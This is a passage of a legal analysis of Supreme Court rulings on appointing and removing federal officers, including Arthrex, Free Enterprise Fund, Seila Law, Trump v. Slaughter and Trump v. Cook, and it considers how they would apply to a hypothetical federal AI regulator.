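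Scalia defined inferior officers as those "whose work is directed and supervised at some level" by people whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed. The Coast Guard judges had two supervisors. The Judge Advocate General set their rules of procedure and could remove them from judicial duty without giving a reason, but he could not reverse their rulings or use the threat of removal to influence a case. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, another executive body, could reverse their rulings, but it had to accept any finding of guilt supported by some competent evidence. Neither supervisor had complete control, but Scalia emphasized that the judges could not make a final decision for the United States unless other executive officers let them.

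All nine justices agreed on the result. Rehnquist and two other members of the *Morrison* majority joined Scalia's opinion. Only David Souter did not accept all of its reasoning. He agreed that an officer without a superior cannot be inferior, but he thought that having a superior was not enough to make an officer inferior. Souter suggested that the Solicitor General may well be a principal officer, even though the statute says he assists the Attorney General. He would have continued to examine an officer's powers and duties, as Rehnquist had in *Morrison*.

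Under Scalia's definition, an AI director closely supervised by the Secretary of Commerce could be an inferior officer however important her work was. Under Souter's, she might need Senate confirmation if she had authority over a whole industry, even if the Secretary could overrule her. Later majorities have built on Scalia's definition. Morrison herself fits it poorly, because the Attorney General could neither reverse her decisions nor fire her at will.

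### The patent judges

The Court next had to decide how much supervision was enough. In 2015 Arthrex, a medical-device company, obtained a patent on a device for reattaching soft tissue to bone. It later accused a competitor, Smith & Nephew, of infringement. Smith & Nephew asked the Patent and Trademark Office to reconsider the patent, and three administrative patent judges found it invalid.

The Secretary of Commerce appoints these judges, who number more than 200, and may dismiss one only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", a civil service standard. A Senate-confirmed Director heads the patent office. Under a 2011 statute, only the board on which the judges sat could rehear a case, so the Director could not reverse their decisions.

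In *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021), five justices held that administrative patent judges had more power than an inferior officer may have, because no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. The Director of the Patent and Trademark Office could influence the judges by setting their pay, issuing guidance on patent law and choosing who heard each case. The government added that he could pack a rehearing panel with people who shared his views. Chief Justice John Roberts replied, "That is not the solution. It is the problem." He reasoned that such maneuvers would let the Director get the result he wanted without taking responsibility for it. The losing party could appeal to a federal court, but Roberts required a supervisor within the executive branch.

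To solve the problem, the lower court had struck out the judges' tenure protection so that the Secretary could fire them at will. The Supreme Court instead kept the protection and set aside the bar on the Director reviewing the judges' decisions. The vote was five to four on the violation and seven to two on the remedy, according to SCOTUSblog's *Justices scale back "unreviewable authority" of administrative patent judges*. Roberts explained that agency heads can normally review their subordinates' decisions. The Director did not have to review every case, so long as he could choose to.

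*Arthrex* is therefore good authority that someone with tenure protection can still be an inferior officer. It gives less support for the constitutionality of the protection itself, because the parties argued only about the Appointments Clause and the justices did not examine whether the civil service standard took too much power from the President.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the arrangement was unconstitutional but objected to the remedy. He wrote that Congress could have had the Senate confirm the judges or returned the power to cancel patents to the courts, and he thought the choice belonged to Congress. He also noted arguments that Congress had deliberately kept the Director out of the judges' decisions to make the judges more impartial. Anyone drafting an AI statute should worry that if Congress tries to keep politicians out of decisions on individual models, a court may let a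 politician review those decisions while leaving the good-cause clause untouched. The AI regulator's director would then keep her job security but lose the final say, which the clause may have been meant to protect.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021), thought that officials who sat beneath both the Director and the Secretary were obviously inferior officers. He also disputed the majority's history. Roberts had emphasized that principal officers traditionally controlled patents, beginning in 1790 with a board that included Thomas Jefferson. Thomas cited laws of 1793 and 1836 that let people of lower rank make final decisions in patent disputes. Roberts considered those examples weak because the arbitrators and examiners had each assembled to settle a single issue and may not have been officers.

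Thomas also asked whether a line prosecutor would now need a principal officer's approval for every plea deal. Roberts avoided the question by limiting the ruling to adjudication, meaning the deciding of individual cases. It is therefore unclear whether the ruling applies to inspectors, investigators and rule-writers.

Thomas wrote in his dissent that the Secretary could fire a patent judge who "consistently fails to follow instructions", and the three liberal justices joined that part of his opinion. The passage resembles Scalia's suggestion in *Morrison* that good cause includes refusing supervision. If a court read an AI director's good-cause clause the same way, the Secretary would keep most of his control over her, which would help to establish that she is an inferior officer. But the clause would also protect her less if she refused to clear a model.

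### Removal and review together

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force consists of sixteen volunteer medical experts who grade services such as cancer screening. Their grades were only advisory until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover, at no charge to patients, any service graded A or B. Braidwood Management, a health and wellness center with about 70 employees, objected to covering some of those services. It argued that the task force's members were principal officers and therefore needed Senate confirmation. The statute required them to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure", which Braidwood said meant that nobody could supervise them.

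Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for a six-justice majority in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), rejected the argument. He relied on the power of the Secretary of Health and Human Services to remove the members and to block their recommendations. The Secretary could fire the members at will because he appointed them and no statute limited their removal. A recommendation took at least a year to become binding, and during that time the Secretary could ask the members to withdraw it and replace those who refused. He could also block a recommendation directly under his general authority over the Public Health Service, or issue a regulation requiring his approval before any recommendation took effect.

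SCOTUSblog noted that the justices stopped just short of holding that at-will removal alone makes an officer inferior. Kavanaugh was more definite that review by a superior can be enough by itself, but only for officers who decide cases. He wrote that an adjudicator whose decisions a superior can review "may be considered inferior even if not removable at will", and cited the patent judges as an example.

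Two other parts of the opinion would affect how Congress drafts an AI office. First, the word "independent" does not create removal protection, and Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to take away at-will removal. Second, a superior need not be able to order a subordinate to act, so long as he can stop what the subordinate does. The Secretary therefore did not need the power to make the task force award an A. Kavanaugh pointed out that when the members declined to recommend a service, insurers remained free to cover it or not. But if an AI director had power over releases, her refusal to act could keep a company's model off the market, so her superior would probably need the power to reverse refusals as well as approvals.

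The Court has now ruled on offices with several combinations of removal and review:

| Office | Could a superior fire the officer at will? | Could a superior in the executive branch reverse the officer's decisions? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent counsel (1988) | No | No | Inferior |
| Coast Guard appeal judges (1997) | Yes, from judicial duty | Yes, with limits on questions of fact | Inferior |
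| Patent judges under the 2011 statute | No | No | Too powerful for an inferior officer |
| Patent judges after the 2021 ruling | No | Yes | Inferior |
| Preventive-services task force (2025) | Yes | Yes | Inferior |

A good-cause clause takes away the first control, so the case for inferior rank depends much more on the second. The independent counsel is the only officer in the table who kept inferior rank without either control, and her job was temporary and limited to one matter. The patent judges, whose jobs were permanent, also lacked both controls and did not keep inferior rank.

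If the Secretary of Commerce appointed the AI director under a good-cause clause and could reverse her rulings on particular models, she would probably be an inferior officer, at least for those rulings. Her status would be less certain if she also wrote rules or opened investigations that the Secretary could not stop. Congress could strengthen the case that she is an inferior officer by giving him authority over those too, but this would further reduce her independence. He could already clear a model she had refused to clear, though he would have to do so in his own name and without firing her. If Congress instead made her decisions final, she would probably need presidential nomination and Senate confirmation, which would put her outside the *Perkins* rule.

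### The accounting board

Congress cannot always protect an inferior officer from removal without cause. In 2010, the Court set an important limit on such protection in a case about a regulator with wide powers over a single industry.

After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Every firm that took part in auditing public companies, American or foreign, had to register with the Board, pay an annual fee and follow its rules. The rules could govern almost any aspect of a firm's practice, including how it hired and promoted people, supervised audits and accepted new clients. The Board routinely inspected firms and could demand documents and testimony. In disciplinary proceedings, it could fine a firm up to $15 million and an individual up to $750,000, ban a person from working with any registered firm, or permanently revoke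 a firm's registration. Willfully breaking a Board rule was a federal crime punishable by up to twenty years in prison.

Congress had modeled the Board on private bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange, which discipline their own members. The Board was formally a nonprofit corporation so that it could pay enough to recruit from the private sector, and its chairman earned $673,000. The parties nevertheless agreed that, for constitutional purposes, the Board was part of the government and its five members were officers.

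The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appointed the members to five-year terms. It had to approve the Board's rules and could change its sanctions, but it could remove a member only on three grounds:

- a willful violation of the 2002 act, the Board's rules or the securities laws;
- a willful abuse of authority;
- a failure, without reasonable excuse, to enforce the rules.

The Commission also had to hold a formal hearing before removing a member, who could then challenge the removal in court. Roberts remarked that cheating on taxes was not among these grounds. The parties agreed that the SEC's commissioners themselves had the traditional good-cause protection.

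The Board inspected Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm, criticized its auditing and opened a formal investigation. The firm and a nonprofit to which it belonged sued. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five to four that the two layers of protection together were unconstitutional.

Roberts focused on who decided whether there was good cause to remove a Board member. In *Morrison* the Attorney General made that decision, and the President could fire the Attorney General at will. For the Board, the SEC's commissioners decided, and the President could not fire them at will. If he thought a Board member was neglecting her duties and the commissioners disagreed, he could not remove her, nor could he remove them merely for disagreeing. Roberts also saw no clear limit on the number of layers of protection if the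 Court allowed two. At oral argument, the government would not concede that even five would be too many.

Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent defended the arrangement by arguing that the Board's work required technical experts free of politics. He also argued that a President's influence over an agency often depends less on firing people than on the agency's budget and its relations with other agencies. Supporters of an expert AI regulator will recognize the first argument. Roberts accepted that government needs expertise but asked why the Board's task required more than one layer of insulation when so many others did not. That is a fair reply to a defense of two layers, but it does not show that one layer is too many. Roberts rejected Breyer's second argument, saying that the framers had not made liberty depend on "such bureaucratic minutiae".

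The Court cured the violation by striking out the Board members' own removal protection. The Board continued to operate, but the SEC could now fire its members at will. This removal power and the SEC's other oversight powers made the members inferior officers under *Edmond*. The SEC's control over the Board's functions did not justify the second layer of protection, partly because the SEC could not "start, stop, or alter" individual investigations. A legislator who relies on a superior's review powers to justify protecting an AI director should therefore check that those powers cover the director's daily enforcement work.

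The ruling left single-layer protection in place. Roberts wrote that the Court did not take issue with good-cause limits in general, and he described *Perkins* and *Morrison* as cases about how principal officers may remove their own inferiors. An AI director would have had one layer of protection if a Secretary of Commerce who served at will could fire her only for cause, and two if a commission with its own tenure protection had appointed her and could fire her only for cause.

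The decision also suggests that policy disagreement alone is not good cause. The government did not claim that the SEC could remove a Board member simply for disagreeing with its policies, and Roberts found no support for such a claim in the precedents. This does not necessarily contradict Thomas's later remark about patent judges, since an official can disagree with a policy and still follow instructions. Neither opinion settles what happens when an official is told to approve something she believes the law does not permit.

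### Seila Law and "limited duties"

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 with a single Director, who served a five-year term and whom the President could remove only for the three traditional causes. When the Bureau demanded documents from Seila Law, a California law firm, the firm refused, arguing that the Director's protection was unconstitutional. Five justices agreed in *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020).

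Roberts started from the rule that a President may remove executive officers at will and treated the decisions allowing protection as exceptions. He read *Humphrey's Executor* as creating one exception for certain expert commissions, and *Perkins* and *Morrison* as creating another for "inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". Quoting an opinion Kavanaugh wrote as an appeals judge, he said these exceptions marked the "outermost constitutional limits" of what the Court had allowed up to then.

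Under the *Morrison* test, a legislator could try to show that a new office did not impede the President. If Roberts's phrase is a rule, the legislator must instead show that the office fits that short description, and most regulators would not fit it.

There is a good case for reading it as a rule. Roberts used it to explain why *Morrison* did not justify the Director's removal protection. She administered nineteen consumer-protection statutes and could seek heavy penalties against private businesses, while the independent counsel in *Morrison* had power "trained inward" on senior officials, in a matter where the Justice Department had a potential conflict of interest. Ten years earlier, Roberts had also framed the accounting case around an inferior officer who "determines the policy and enforces the laws". In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court cited *Seila Law* as a refusal to extend *Humphrey's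 Executor* to new situations, and the same caution could apply to *Morrison*. On this reading, Congress could not give good-cause removal protection to an AI director who wrote safety standards or ran a licensing program, even if the Secretary of Commerce supervised her closely.

The phrase can be read as a description of two past decisions rather than a rule. Everyone agreed that the Director was a principal officer, so the Court did not need a rule about inferior ones. The words "up to now" also leave room for later cases. And the phrase does not fit either precedent especially well. In *Perkins*, the Court upheld the cadet engineer's protection because of who had appointed him, without considering how limited his duties were. Morrison ran her own office, so she had some administrative authority. Rehnquist had written that she lacked "significant" administrative authority, but Roberts's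 summary dropped the adjective. Taken literally, the summary would exclude Morrison, whose protection it was meant to explain.

Justice Elena Kagan objected more broadly in dissent, arguing that *Morrison* was not an exception at all. She said Rehnquist had stated a general standard for officers and had mentioned the independent counsel's inferior rank only when applying that standard to the facts. Her reading is closer to what Rehnquist wrote, but only three other justices joined her.

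The descriptive reading is the better account of what the Court decided in 2020, but it may be a poor guide to what the Court would do next. Lower-court judges give weight to the Supreme Court's considered statements even when the result did not depend on them, and Roberts chose to define the exception narrowly when he could have said only that the Director was not an inferior officer.

Even if the phrase were a rule, courts would have to interpret it, because "limited" could refer to an officer's subject, her time in office or her discretion. An office that dealt only with the few most capable AI models would have a narrow subject, but its director might still decide whether any of them reached the public. A court would probably give more weight to that power than to the narrow subject.

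### Administrative law judges

Administrative law judges preside over agency hearings, and an AI regulator that imposed penalties after hearings might well use them. Their duties are limited by most standards, so they seem to fit Roberts's phrase better than the head of a regulator would. The difficulty is that they have more than one layer of protection from removal. An agency may remove a judge only for good cause, which the Merit Systems Protection Board must establish after a hearing, and Congress gave the board's members good-cause protection too.

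In a footnote to the accounting-board decision, Roberts had left open whether it applied to these judges. He observed that many of them decide cases instead of enforcing the law or making policy, and that some only make recommendations. Whether they were officers was also disputed then. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Supreme Court held in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) that the SEC's judges, who had career appointments to positions created by statute, were officers. That made a challenge to their removal protection much easier to bring.

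The federal appeals courts then disagreed with one another. In *Decker Coal Co. v. Pehringer* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld the removal protection of a Labor Department judge. The court stressed that the judge only decided cases and that executive officials could review the decisions. In *Jarkesy v. SEC* (2022), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the removal protection of the SEC's judges was unconstitutional because it had two layers. The Supreme Court affirmed that judgment in 2024 because the defendant had a right to a jury, and it did not rule on removal.

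In February 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer defend multiple layers of removal protection for administrative law judges. That August, in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board*, the Fifth Circuit upheld preliminary injunctions that stopped the labor board from proceeding against SpaceX and two other employers. It found that the employers would probably succeed in showing that the protections against removal for both the board's members and its administrative law judges were unconstitutional. Because the ruling concerned preliminary injunctions, it did not finally decide the constitutional question.

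The Fifth Circuit also held that having to appear before officials with unlawful protection was itself an injury that a court could not remedy after the hearing. Other appeals courts have required evidence that the removal limit affected the challenger's case. If the Fifth Circuit's approach applied to an AI regulator, a developer in Texas could try to halt a penalty case at the start by challenging the hearing judge's removal protection, without showing that the judge was biased or that any President had wanted to fire her.

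## What Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook decided in June 2026

On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down good-cause protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, five of the nine justices upheld that protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and refused to let the President fire one governor without first hearing her answer to the charges. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions. An AI commission would probably have powers much like the FTC's and would lack a history like the central bank's.

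### The firing of Rebecca Slaughter

President Donald Trump nominated Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her for a second term in 2024. When he returned to office in January 2025, the Commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair, and the outgoing chair, Lina Khan, resigned, as is customary. In March, while his nominee for Khan's seat awaited a Senate vote, he fired Slaughter and the other remaining Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He told them their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities and that Article II allowed him to remove them.

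Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which considered itself bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. That decision had upheld the same clause in the same agency's statute, and the court of appeals saw no prospect that the government would win the appeal. The Supreme Court suspended the order protecting her and took the case before the court of appeals had ruled.

Roberts began with the framers' choice of a single President. In most states at the time, a governor needed a council's consent to act, and the framers thought this let officials hide their faults behind one another. They put one person in charge so that voters would know whom to blame. Alexander Hamilton called the officers below the President his "assistants or deputies". Roberts reasoned that officers who could use the President's power against his wishes would not really be subordinate to him, so the executive power must include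 the power to remove them at will.

*Humphrey's Executor* was the main obstacle. Roberts pointed out that Justice Sutherland had protected the FTC because he understood it to exercise "no part of the executive power". In *Morrison*, the Court had acknowledged that even the FTC of 1935 had some power that would now count as executive. On Roberts's reading, *Humphrey's* therefore covered only bodies with no executive power. "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it," he wrote. He found the decision poorly reasoned, inconsistent with later cases and unworkable, and he listed five tests that judges and lawyers had drawn from it.

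### Binding rules, in-house cases and lawsuits

The FTC enforces some 80 statutes, and Roberts identified three kinds of power that made its work clearly executive.

The FTC writes rules with the force of law. Congress banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices and left the Commission to specify what they are. The Commission also decides which documents a company must hand over before buying another, and how websites must get parents' consent before collecting children's data. Sutherland had called this kind of work quasi-legislative, but Roberts called it executive because the agency is carrying out a law that Congress has already made. The same would be true of an AI commission that decided which tests satisfied a statutory duty to test models adequately.

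The FTC also investigates companies and tries cases against them before its own tribunal. It can require a company to obey its orders or face fines before the dispute reaches a court. An AI regulator would have much the same power if it could issue an emergency order stopping a release and then hear the developer's objections itself.

Finally, the FTC sues on behalf of the United States, and in 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Roberts placed the choice of whom to sue, and for what, at the core of executive authority.

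He did not say how many of these powers an agency needs before the President must control it. But he called each of them executive, and his rule exempts only bodies with no executive power, so the officers of an AI commission with just one of the three would probably lose good-cause protection too.

Filling the commission with experts or balancing it between the parties would not protect its members from removal. By law, no more than three of the FTC's five members could belong to one party, their terms were staggered, and *Humphrey's Executor* had described them as a body of experts, but none of this affected the result. A commission's members are also no better protected now than a single director. In *Seila Law*, Roberts and two other justices had suggested that Congress could fix the consumer bureau's structure by putting several members in charge. After *Slaughter*, that change would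 not protect the members of any agency with powers like these. An AI director who answered only to the President would also be a principal officer, and he could fire her without giving a reason if she refused to clear a model.

### Reading the opinion for inferior officers

The ruling is harder to apply to an AI director who works under the Secretary of Commerce. Slaughter was a principal officer, so the Court did not have to rule on inferior officers, and Roberts seems to have taken some care not to.

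One sign is Roberts's account of *Morrison*. He quoted Rehnquist's refusal to let the outcome depend on "rigid categories" and added his own qualification, "at least for inferior officers". That qualification stops someone like Slaughter from relying on *Morrison*, but it also implies that Rehnquist's more flexible approach still governs inferior officers. However, Roberts cited the passage to show how little remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, and he did not endorse the protection that *Morrison* had upheld.

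Justice Joseph Story wrote in 1833 that the vote of 1789 seemed to express Congress's view that it could not abridge the President's removal power. When Roberts quoted the sentence, he inserted "of principal officers" in brackets. A footnote gives the rest of Story's sentence, which confines the point to cases "where the power to appoint was not subject to legislative delegation". Congress may delegate the appointment only of inferior officers, so Story had excluded the group to which the *Perkins* rule later applied. Without the bracketed words, the quotation would have supported a broader presidential power, so Roberts had little reason to add them unless he meant to limit the point to principal officers.

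Roberts also did not overrule *Morrison*, and he did not mention *Perkins*, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in dissent. Elsewhere he wrote that the Court was not determining "the fate of officials not before us".

Other passages suggest the opposite. Roberts wrote that "the President may remove his subordinates at will", and near the end that "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him." A director in the Commerce Department who ordered a company to withdraw a model would be exercising executive power. Taken literally, these sentences would let the President himself fire her at will, whoever had appointed her. Roberts also quoted James Madison on a "chain of dependence" from "the lowest officers" up to the President.

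Sotomayor saw nothing in this reasoning that would limit it to principal officers. If the President cannot have an inferior officer removed at will, she wrote, the chain is broken just the same. She added that at oral argument the government's lawyer had not denied that the logic of his position extended to inferior officers.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority opinion and also wrote separately. He stated the holding twice, both times limiting it to principal officers who exercise executive power in the President's name. His description does not bind other judges, and he also quoted Madison's "chain of dependence." But the description shows that a justice who supported the ruling in full did not think the Court had decided the question of inferior officers.

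The narrower reading more accurately describes what the Court held, but the broader language suggests that the same majority might go further in a later case. Anyone defending an AI director's protection would have to explain why a Secretary's limited power to fire her gives the President enough control.

### What Part III-B left open

In Part III-B, Roberts listed matters the ruling does not settle. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that part, so it had five votes.

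Some bodies created by Congress have no executive power. Roberts mentioned the Boy Scouts, Georgetown University and a society of florists, all of which hold charters from Congress. He also cited the Court's earlier distinction between bringing lawsuits and gathering information for Congress. That distinction could matter to an AI office with no power to give orders.

Roberts also left open whether officials can have removal protection if people outside the executive branch have traditionally done their work. He gave the Federal Reserve as an example, to the extent that it follows the First and Second Banks of the United States.

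The last group consists of judges on courts that Congress has created outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims. The government had agreed that they raised different questions. Defenders of an AI tribunal that only decided disputes between developers and the regulator might argue that it belongs in this group. They could also cite *Wiener*, which Roberts described as a case about a solely adjudicatory body and did not expressly overrule. But he had just called the FTC's in-house adjudication executive, which makes this argument harder. The majority did not answer Sotomayor's questions about what made the Tax Court different and how courts should treat a board that mostly judges cases but also does other things.

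### The dissent and the majority's replies

Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Sotomayor's dissent. Sotomayor argued first from precedent. The Court had unanimously upheld the FTC's removal clause, and had since accepted protection for officers whose work was admittedly executive. Roberts replied that she was defending a different decision from the one Sutherland wrote, since neither she nor Slaughter claimed that the FTC exercised no executive power. Roberts has the stronger argument about Sutherland's reasoning, but Sotomayor could fairly answer that Congress had relied on the result.

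She gave many examples of that reliance. Weeks after *Humphrey's Executor*, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to use the ruling. Dozens of agencies followed, and more than a dozen Presidents accepted them. She expected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to be among the agencies that would lose their independence. It licenses a hazardous technology, which makes it an obvious model for an AI regulator. She also thought at-will removal would undermine other safeguards. A President can get around a rule on party balance by firing every member of the other party, and by the time of the decision the FTC had only two commissioners left.

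Roberts answered that long practice cannot make an unconstitutional arrangement lawful. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court had struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive actions without passing a new law, although Congress had enacted nearly 300 such provisions over fifty years. He said no branch could gain another's power by "adverse possession", the rule that lets a long-term occupier claim someone else's land. Sotomayor replied that *Chadha* had rested on the Constitution's explicit instructions for passing laws, whereas the Constitution has none about removal.

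Sotomayor also read the vote of 1789 narrowly, as settling only whether the Senate must consent to a removal. She quoted Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar broadly sympathetic to the majority's view, who wrote in 2006 that the vote did not deny Congress the authority to modify the President's removal power. Roberts considered the two questions "one and the same." He reasoned that if removal is part of the executive power, Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit pardons or vetoes. That answer assumes the point in dispute, because the Constitution could give the President a removal power and still let Congress regulate it.

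Sotomayor and Roberts disagreed most deeply about what good government requires. Sotomayor accepted that accountability to the President is valuable, but she also valued stability and impartial administration, and she thought elected politicians should decide how to balance them. Like Breyer in the accounting-board case, she added that Presidents had other means of influence, such as naming the FTC's chair. Roberts answered that agencies outside the President's control remain political, because they often become more obedient to Congress, and he cited a 2001 article that Kagan wrote as a professor. He also objected that Slaughter's test, which asked only whether Congress had acted reasonably, would let Congress take over the Department of Commerce and most of the Department of Justice.

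Gorsuch also argued that the neutral expert is a myth. William Humphrey, the commissioner Roosevelt fired, was a former congressman with ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had recently investigated. Gorsuch wrote that Humphrey's main qualification seemed to have been loyalty to the Republican Party. A good-cause clause does not require appointees to be experts, and it protects a partisan appointee as firmly as a scientist.

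But Gorsuch also worried about the consequences of the ruling he had joined. It gave the President control of independent agencies that make law and decide cases, powers Congress had perhaps given them because it thought he would not control them. A company that had fallen out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, he wrote, but not a new rule from another and a prosecution as well. Congress could not easily take the powers back, because a President can veto a bill that does so. Gorsuch wanted the courts to enforce stricter limits on how much lawmaking Congress may hand to agencies.

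Because the AI regulator does not yet exist, Congress can still decide how much power to give it, knowing that the President will be able to fire its head. If Congress only told the regulator to keep AI safe and left the rest to its rules, developers could use Gorsuch's arguments to challenge the statute itself.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

Lisa Cook joined the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in 2022 and was serving a fourteen-year term that would run to 2038. The statute lets the President remove a governor only "for cause". On August 20, 2025, the director of a federal housing agency posted a letter on social media accusing her of mortgage fraud in 2021, before she took office. According to the letter, she had named homes in two states as her principal residence at the same time to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she "must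 resign, now!!!". On August 25, he told her she was fired. No President had tried to fire a governor before in the central bank's 111 years.

A district court ordered that Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order. Sotomayor, Kagan, Brett Kavanaugh and Jackson joined Roberts in refusing. Thomas, Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett each wrote a dissent, and Gorsuch joined Alito's. The ruling was interim, and the majority did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud or whether the President could remove her for it after a proper procedure.

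The government did not dispute that the governors' protection was constitutional, but Thomas did. Roberts answered him with a history that began in the Revolutionary War. After printing so much money that its currency became almost worthless, the Continental Congress created the Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private stockholders. The First Congress followed the same pattern with the First Bank of the United States in 1791. When Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816, it let the President appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors. Hamilton had warned that even the "suspicion" of political manipulation could destroy a bank's credit.

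Roberts conceded that today's Federal Reserve is far more powerful, but he did not think the Constitution limited central banking to its eighteenth-century form. He considered it enough that the modern institution followed the same principle, that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy.

Thomas thought the comparison with the early banks failed because they provided banking services to the government and had no sovereign power. The Board writes binding rules and can fine banks up to $1 million a day for violating its reporting requirements, which is executive work by the standards of *Slaughter*. He also objected that the Board's founders had looked to Europe, especially the German central bank, and had ridiculed the American tradition. These objections are substantial, and the majority's answer depends on how generally one describes that tradition. In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor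 agreed that the Founders had wanted to keep some government functions clear of politics, but did not see why monetary policy should be the only one.

Kavanaugh defended settling the matter at once on the practical ground that, after *Slaughter*, doubt about the central bank's independence could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. Barrett objected that the Court should not have discussed the issue in an interim ruling. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, called the decision narrow, which was true of what Cook herself had won. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) lists the constitutionality of the governors' protection among the Court's holdings.

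### What the President must do before firing a governor

The government argued that courts could not review the President's reasons. Roberts answered that Congress had allowed removal only for cause, and that a court must be able to say what cause means.

The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was cause for removal, though it accepted that a policy disagreement alone was not. Cook argued that cause covered only poor performance in office or ineligibility for it, and so could not include private conduct before her appointment. Roberts rejected both definitions and set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main question is whether the misconduct shows that the governor is unfit for the post, or whether the President simply wants a more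 congenial replacement. If a President could use any past misstep as a pretext for removal, governors would keep that in mind when they voted.

Cook won on procedure. Roberts held that the President had to tell her the charges and let her respond before he made a final decision. At a minimum, he had to give her an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline. A social media post did not meet that standard. The President does not have to meet the governor or hold anything like a trial, and an exchange of documents is enough. He may try again to remove Cook if he follows the procedure.

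The statute does not mention notice or a hearing. Roberts relied on Supreme Court decisions from 1901 and 1903, which called both "essential" when an officer has a fixed term. He presumed that Congress knew this when it created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Thomas replied that other laws of the period spelled out such procedures, and that the passage Roberts relied on was a single line of dicta, meaning that it was not needed to decide the case. The officers in both earlier cases had lost because they had no fixed terms. Roberts agreed that the passage was a single line but denied that it was dicta.

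The procedural rule rests on the combination of a fixed term and a limit on removal, not on anything specific to banking, so it should also apply to an AI officer who has both, provided that the limit is constitutional. A fixed term alone would not be enough. Roberts explained that if the President can remove an officer at will, the term only sets the longest time she may serve. The substantial threshold for cause may be harder to extend to an AI officer, because Roberts tied it to the central bank's special history and role.

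### Whether an AI regulator could claim a similar history

A lawyer for an AI regulator would start with Roberts's remark that the Federal Reserve need not be a copy of its predecessors. Decisions about AI models, like decisions about interest rates, could tempt a government to accept long-term danger for short-term gain. A President might want an American model released quickly to impress voters or help a business ally. If the public suspected that a safety review had been decided for political reasons, it might stop trusting the regulator's approvals, much as Hamilton feared that suspicion would ruin a bank.

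This argument is reasonable as policy, but the Court's exemption for the Federal Reserve rested on more than the usefulness of independence. Roberts relied on banks that early Congresses had deliberately placed beyond the President's full control, and he cited no comparable body that oversaw private technology. The closest early example in the Court's recent cases is the patent board of 1790, but Thomas Jefferson sat on it as a member of the Cabinet. Modern practice does not make up for the lack of an early example. In *Slaughter*, 140 years of independent commissions did not preserve the FTC commissioners' removal protection, and an AI regulator would have no track record.

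Congress could not safely avoid the problem by assigning AI regulation to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, Roberts wrote that the ruling did not suggest Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Reviewing the safety of AI models would almost certainly be such a power.

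## Whether inferior officers can still be protected after Slaughter

About a month after *Slaughter*, a federal trial judge held that the ruling did not let the President fire inferior officers at will. In November 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a different kind of limit on removing an inferior officer. The board that hears most federal workers' appeals had already taken the government's side, and by early December the Supreme Court had not addressed the question. An AI director who worked under the Secretary of Commerce would have a stake in these disputes.

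### FEMA's chief financial officer

Mary Comans was the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). She supervised about 450 employees, managed a budget of roughly $45 billion and belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the career civil service. By statute, the government could remove her only for misconduct, neglect of duty, malfeasance or refusing certain transfers, and only after giving her 30 days' notice and a chance to answer.

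On February 11, 2025, Comans received a memorandum removing her immediately. The memorandum relied on Article II and gave no cause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Comans v. Executive Office of the President*. FEMA's parent department said publicly that it had fired her for going around her superiors to pay for luxury hotel rooms for migrants in New York. If the department could have proved that, it might have had a ground for removal under the statute. Because the memorandum relied on the Constitution instead, her lawsuit directly tested whether Congress could limit her removal at all.

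*Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes and opposes two arguments the government made. The first was that the *Perkins* rule now covers only inferior officers with "limited duties" and no policymaking or administrative authority, as Chief Justice Roberts described them in *Seila Law*. The second was that the principles of *Slaughter* are not limited to principal officers. In the government's view, Roberts had recognized only two exceptions to at-will removal, for officers without executive power and for "functions traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch", and Comans fell under neither.

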